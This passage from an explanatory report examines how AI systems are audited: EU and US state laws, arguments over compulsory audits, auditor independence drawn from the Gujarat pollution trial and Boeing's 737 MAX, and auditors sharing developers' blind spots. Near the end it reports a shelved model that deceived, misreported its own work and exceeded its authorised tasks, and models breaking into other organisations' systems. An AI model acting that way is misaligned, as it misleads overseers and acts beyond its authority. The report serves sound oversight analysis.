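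Certificates last up to five years for products and four for the listed uses, and the assessor must examine any change that could affect compliance. This suits components that change rarely. It would be awkward for a component like the hypothetical request filter, which its developer updates every 24 hours, unless the developer and assessor agreed beforehand which updates need examining.

Providers must register most systems from the listed areas in an EU database, much of which is public, but nobody has to publish the notified body's assessment report.

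### Outside evaluators under the code of practice

The request filter is probably not a high-risk system under the Act. It falls under separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots. Those rules are strictest for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

Developers can show that they meet these rules by following a code of practice, published in July 2025. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that the code specifies when independent assessment is required. Developers who sign its safety chapter must test the model for each systemic risk themselves and also have qualified independent evaluators test it. They can skip the outside evaluators only if the model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe,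 or if they searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

Under the code, evaluation teams should also have enough time, for example 20 working days for most evaluations, and suitable access to the model. Where appropriate, that access includes the model's internal activity and gradients, which Casper and colleagues would call white-box access. The developer sends the evaluators' available reports to the Commission's AI Office and publishes summaries where needed to assess or reduce the risk.

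Words such as "adequate" and "appropriate" are open to interpretation, but the code requires more than a review of documents. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, so it must show its compliance with the Act another way. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for these models. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access, including to source code.

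### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. When they release a new model, they must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. An earlier draft would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

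New York's RAISE Act, like SB 53, doesn't require an outside audit. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, amendments in 2026 brought it close to SB 53, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to developers of about the same size as SB 53 does, gives them 72 hours to report a serious incident, and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

### Registering auditors before requiring audits

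In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that regulate auditors instead of developers. Both concern "covered AI audits", which assess the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A university team that tested a chatbot's answers for its own research would probably not be conducting a covered audit.

AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer or conduct a covered AI audit without registering. Registered auditors must describe their methods, follow recognised standards where these exist, meet independence rules and keep their evidence for ten years. Their audit reports must include the scope, results, supporting evidence and possible remedies (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026).

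The auditor must also disclose anything in scope that was not assessed and any material gaps in evidence or access. *Audit Cards* found that existing reports usually omit how much access the evaluators had, so this requirement is an improvement for readers. However, the law requires the auditor to give the report to the audited company, not to the public.

SB 813 adds a voluntary tier above the registry. The state will designate some auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs) if they show they can assess AI risks and choose sound ways to measure them. An IVO must report each year on its methods, governance and funding, but need not report what its audits found. According to the chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no company has to hire an IVO or undergo a covered audit to develop or operate AI in California.

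SB 813 gives companies a reason to get an audit. If someone sues over harm that an AI system allegedly caused, the company's audit to an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* suggests that courts may treat the audit as a mitigating factor, though the exact meaning is unclear.

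Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued an executive order that brought the deadlines forward. The state must now publish its criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027 instead of the start of 2028, and open the registry by 1 December 2027.

SB 1119, a narrower California law also signed in September, does require independent child safety audits of companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*.

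### Proposals for compulsory audits

The executive order also asked a panel of experts how to strengthen the state's laws. The panel's November recommendations would require outside verification of major developers throughout training, development and use. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, licensed verifiers would turn state standards into tests, get sufficient access to the models and give regulators unredacted findings. The state might also assign the auditors itself, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The recommendations are not binding unless the legislature passes them.

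In July 2026, Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress, with IVOs as one of its main provisions. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that legislators in Connecticut and Virginia have also taken steps towards using IVOs. The federal government may resist state rules, since, according to Akin's *Executive Order N-5-26*, a presidential order of December 2025 told agencies to block or override state AI regulations they consider burdensome.

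The table compares the main rules, with the California recommendations as the only proposal among them.

| Rule | Who must have an outside audit | Who does it | Access | Published result | Kind of check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord (voluntary) | The six signatories | An external auditor or evaluator | Not specified | None required | Whether controls work; testing optional |
| EU AI Act, regulated products | Makers of products that already need outside assessment | Notified body | Documents and data; weights as a last resort | No full report | Documents first, then tests, then the model |
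| EU AI Act, biometrics | Providers that have not fully applied official standards | Notified body | Same | Database entry for most systems; no full report | Same |
| EU AI Act, other listed uses | Nobody | The provider itself | Not applicable | Database entry for most systems | Provider's own review of documents |
| EU code of practice | Signatories with the largest models, with two exceptions | Qualified independent evaluators | Suitable model access, including internals where appropriate | Summaries where needed | Fresh tests of the model |
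| California SB 53 | Nobody | Not applicable | Not applicable | How far outside evaluators took part | None required |
| New York RAISE Act | Nobody | Not applicable | Not applicable | Developer's own safety documents | None required |
| California AB 1405 and SB 813 | Nobody | Registered auditors, some designated as IVOs | Not specified; auditor must report gaps | Auditors' details and methods, not findings | Internal controls; method depends on standards |
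| California recommendations (proposal) | Major developers | Licensed verifiers | "Sufficient" access to models | Unredacted findings go to regulators | Repeated tests of the model |

None of these rules requires anyone to re-run a developer's training or train a second model. The closest provision is the EU's, which allows an assessor to look at the training data.

### The case for compulsory audits

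Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, argues that the industry can't be left to "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. A report that Newsom commissioned from academic experts in 2024 made the argument in more detail. According to the summary in Jackson (2025), *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say*, developers don't always volunteer information about their data, security or testing, and compulsory outside evaluation would give them a reason to improve beforehand and could reduce their legal exposure.

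METR's experience supports the first part of this. Even Anthropic, which had volunteered for review, corrected its report only after METR asked questions. A company with more to hide would be less likely to volunteer.

Koivula and Tlaie want AI to have trusted inspectors before its first disaster, and they draw on the history of steam boilers. After a boiler explosion killed someone at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 business owners set up an association to inspect boilers. It became the first TÜV, one of the bodies that now inspect cars and certify medical devices. This history also shows that a voluntary scheme can come before legal requirements, which is roughly what supporters of the White House accord hope for. The accord suggests that turning its steps into law over time may make sense.

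OpenAI supported both California laws and urged Congress to adopt mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

### The case against

The Business Software Alliance, a trade association whose members include Microsoft, Oracle and OpenAI, makes the fullest opposing case in a letter. BSA (2026) objects that California is creating a class of official auditors before deciding which uses of AI need an audit or what an audit should examine. It argues that methods vary with the system and the risk, so official approval now could favour whichever methods are already available.

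BSA also thinks the bar for auditors is too low. SB 813 doesn't require an IVO to have a record of similar work, accreditation under a recognised scheme, or independently validated methods. A state designation could still persuade customers and courts that the auditor is good. Because an audit can help a company in a lawsuit, BSA expects companies to buy audits defensively, making the voluntary scheme compulsory in practice.

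These objections have some merit. A company that wants an audit for use in court has little reason to pay for a thorough one, and the result could be what safety engineers call paper safety. But the remedy for weak qualifications is to make them stricter. BSA would prefer companies to run risk management programmes and assess the impact of their own systems, but these first-party checks can't show an outsider whether the company's account is complete and honest.

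A law can compel a company to admit auditors, but it can't give them a method for finding a well-hidden flaw, which is a harder problem. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that test results are informative outside the settings tested (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, said that results become less reliable when the tests cover several agents working together instead of a single model.

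In June 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* raised a related objection to one proposal for regulating the most capable models. The proposed audits depended on evaluation methods and certified assessors that did not yet exist and would probably take years to develop. If lawmakers require audits too early, companies may get certificates for whatever auditors already know how to measure. California reduces that risk by setting criteria for auditors in 2027 and leaving any duty to hire them until later. But developers there can keep releasing models for at least another year without a general duty to give an auditor access.

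## Does it matter who chooses and pays the auditor?

Under the White House accord, each company hires its own outside auditor. The auditor may hesitate to give bad news to a client that decides whether to hire it again. Even an auditor without that worry may miss a fault if it relies on the developer's tests and tools.

An auditor needs two kinds of independence. It has independence of interest if its income, career and future work don't depend on what it finds. It has independence of method if it uses its own tests, data and tools.

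An auditor can have one kind of independence without the other. If a university hospital had simply repeated Epic's own test of its sepsis model, it would have had only independence of interest, since it would have gained nothing from a good result. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, each used its own tests, but they lacked independence of interest because they are competitors.

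### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The clearest evidence on independence of interest comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential for pollution have had to submit a yearly audit to the state regulator. Each factory chooses and pays its audit firm, which is supposed to measure emissions three times a year.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions over two years. They left about half under the usual system and changed four things for the rest:

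1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, about $900. Factories under the usual system reported paying about 24,000, which was less than it typically cost to take the measurements.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' measurements.
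4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their figures matched the colleges'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The colleges also visited some factories under the usual system to check how accurate ordinary audits were. Auditors had reported that soot and dust from boiler chimneys were within the legal limit at 93 percent of factories, but 59 percent of the colleges' readings were over it. Most of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit, where they would look plausible and attract no attention.

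Across all pollutants, auditors under the usual system reported 29 percentage points more readings as legal than the colleges did. The new system cut this gap by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 points. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more violations at the factories in the new one, so the improvement can't be due only to more honest firms joining the new system.

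Factories in the new system also polluted less, with emissions averaging 0.21 standard deviations below those of the other factories about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The average difference also depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories under the usual system. Capping the highest 1 percent of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues think those readings were genuine.

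The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every factory in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes support one another. If a pool pays the auditors but factories still choose them, factories can shop for a lenient one. Factories can also bribe auditors assigned by a regulator if nobody checks the auditors' work. The pollution that auditors reported under the new system rose sharply when accuracy pay began, which is some evidence that accuracy pay had its own effect.

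Under Gujarat's usual system, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. These rules did not prevent widespread false reporting while factories chose and paid their auditors. Schemes that register or certify AI auditors but let companies pick among them could have the same problem.

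The trial was easier to run than an AI equivalent would be, because a second instrument can check a pollution reading. Nobody has a reference answer for how safe the request filter is, so a regulator could not pay the filter's auditors for accuracy in the same way. The regulator could instead give auditors test models with planted flaws, as in the auditing games, and base part of their pay on how many flaws they find.

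### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets employees of some aircraft manufacturers check designs against its rules on its behalf. At Boeing, these authorised representatives took part in approving the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a faulty sensor had triggered MCAS, new software that automatically pushes the aircraft's nose down.

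The most detailed official account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote. They documented four instances in which Boeing's representatives failed to act in the FAA's interests:

- In 2013, a representative agreed to a plan to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. Boeing employees feared that calling it new would bring more scrutiny and more pilot training.
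- Four representatives knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, which the pilot considered catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. The staff found no evidence that any of the four told the FAA.
- In 2016, a representative questioned whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly, and what faulty sensor data would do to it. Boeing did not properly address these concerns, and the representative did not pass them on to the FAA.
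- One representative knew that Boeing was delivering aircraft with a sensor warning that didn't work, and did not inform the FAA.

Not all of these broke the FAA's rules. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the representatives who responded said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

The Department of Transportation's inspector general reached a similar conclusion. It found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established approval process, but that Boeing's set-up did not ensure that the representatives were "adequately independent". The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

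Boeing's representatives had better access than almost any outside auditor, and at least one of them spotted the problems that later contributed to both crashes, but the FAA had no reliable way to learn what they knew. The case shows that access is much less useful if auditors are afraid to use what they learn, though it doesn't prove that more independent representatives would have prevented the crashes.

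Moving the auditors into government would not remove the problem entirely. The committee's staff also found cases where FAA managers overruled their own technical experts and sided with Boeing.

### Who could pay AI auditors

According to Brundage and colleagues, AI evaluators currently rely on a mix of donations and payments from the companies they assess. An auditor's fee should not depend on its findings, but Brundage and colleagues argue that this isn't enough, because the auditor may still hope for another contract. Unpaid evaluators face a similar pressure, since they need the company's goodwill to get access to its next model.

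Auditors in other industries limit how much of their income can come from one client, typically to 10 or 15 percent. This limit would be hard for auditors of the largest AI developers to meet because there are so few of those developers. A firm that audited all six signatories of the White House accord for equal fees, and had no other clients, would get about 17 percent of its income from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit may have to be higher for AI.

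There are several alternatives to payment by the audited company, but little evidence on how well they work. A regulator could run a common fund, or an industry-wide levy could pay for audits. Pooled funding of this kind is closest to the Gujarat trial, but only if the regulator also assigns the auditors. If an industry body ran the fund, the developers might still influence which auditors got the work.

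Insurers could also pay for audits. An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, so it has a reason to want an accurate audit. That reason is weaker for the worst disasters, because an insurer whose policy pays at most $1 billion loses the same amount whether the damage is $1 billion or $100 billion. Some insurers are moving to exclude AI harm from their policies. Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to work best for the ordinary risks of using AI systems.

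Businesses that use AI in high-stakes work could also pay for audits. They want to know about faults that would affect them, but may care less about harm to other people.

Past employment can also create conflicts of interest. Many of the people best qualified to audit AI developers have worked for one and still own shares in it, which are hard to sell if the company is private. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. They also recommend waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. If a long wait would exclude too many experts, a recent employee could do a narrow technical task under a lead auditor.

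### Who audits the auditors

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the accord for not defining who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. The same firm could even help design a company's safety controls and then assess them. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits and could gain business if the rules favoured firms like it, but the criticism is correct.

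Accreditation would address part of the problem. Brundage and colleagues propose a basic qualification for individual auditors, with further ones for specialities such as biosecurity or testing for dangerous abilities. Organisations with enough qualified staff and good quality control could earn accreditation. This would show that an auditor was competent, but it would not stop the auditor from pleasing a client, as happened in Gujarat.

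Brundage and colleagues therefore also want a body that audits the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Congress created that board in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere, to set standards for the auditors of public companies and discipline those who break them. Companies still choose and pay their own auditors. An AI version could set standards, withdraw accreditation and ask a second auditor with the same access to repeat an audit. They suggest that it have diverse funding and board members from outside the AI and auditing industries, with several governments involved in appointing them, to make it harder for any one interest to control.

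Such a body would need to recheck a larger share of audits when each auditor does fewer. If it rechecks a random 20 percent, an auditor who falsifies ten results has an 89 percent chance of having at least one rechecked. But an AI auditor might complete only one or two large audits a year, and a single falsified audit would have an 80 percent chance of not being rechecked. The body would therefore have to recheck most audits, or at least part of every one.

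### When a company's own tests stop a release

Staff sometimes report bad news about their own company's products, and managers act on it. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after its own tests found that the model fell short of its safety standards. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back.

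Internal testers can start earlier than outsiders and run more tests, so they will probably always catch most faults. A company also has a commercial reason to fix faults such as an agent lying about its work, since customers don't want that. It has less reason to spend money preventing harm to people who aren't its customers.

It is hard to judge from one case how well internal review works, because outsiders seldom learn about the faults a company finds and decides to accept. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. The original news report did not identify them, so outsiders can't check whether OpenAI would have held another model to the same standard. OpenAI's decision to scrap the launch also followed months of scrutiny over incidents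 in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems.

### Auditors with the same blind spots

The colleges in Gujarat measured the same pollutants as the auditors, at the same places and with the same technology. This was the right way to catch false reports, because a large difference suggested that the auditor had made up a figure. But the trial changed the auditors' incentives, not their methods, so a factory that leaked mercury, which neither group measured, could have passed both checks.

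An AI auditor who uses the developer's benchmark will miss whatever the benchmark misses and repeat any errors in its answer key. If the developer has trained on the benchmark, the auditor will get the same inflated score. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures, decide what counts as success and keep their tests private. Companies would promise not to look at, keep or train on the tests without permission. Auditors could also add canaries, distinctive pieces of text that help them find out later whether a model was trained on the tests.

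Whether the auditor uses the same tool as the developer can matter just as much. In the comparison by Sheshadri and colleagues, an AI agent found one model's hidden behaviour in 1 of 16 audits by chat alone and in 15 of 16 with either of two better tools. If the developer has already audited such a model by chat alone, and an outsider's audit is independent of the first, a second audit by chat raises the chance that at least one of them finds the problem only from about 6 to 12 percent. An audit with one of the better tools raises it to about 94 percent.

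Auditors increasingly use language models to write tests, read transcripts and grade answers, and these models can also miss the same problems the developer misses. If the errors of the auditor's model are correlated with those of the developer's model, it may catch less than half of the harmful replies that the developer's model missed, as with the two request filters. If both use the same model with the same instructions, the auditor's copy will miss nearly all of them.

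Choosing an assistant from another company probably helps only a little, judging by Chen's results on exam questions, though the correlation could differ for audit work. An auditor can measure the problem directly by having people read a random sample of the replies that the assistant judged harmless.

Standard procedures make audits easier to compare and supervise, but they push auditors towards the same methods. Brundage and colleagues try to balance these effects by standardising an audit's steps and required evidence while letting auditors choose their tests. They also want a large and varied pool of auditors, partly so that methods differ. At the start of 2026, they estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluations of the most capable models, most of them at a handful of organisations.

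Auditors who disclose their financial ties to a developer could also disclose which benchmarks, tools and AI assistants they have in common with it. A customer could then tell whether a second audit had covered anything new.
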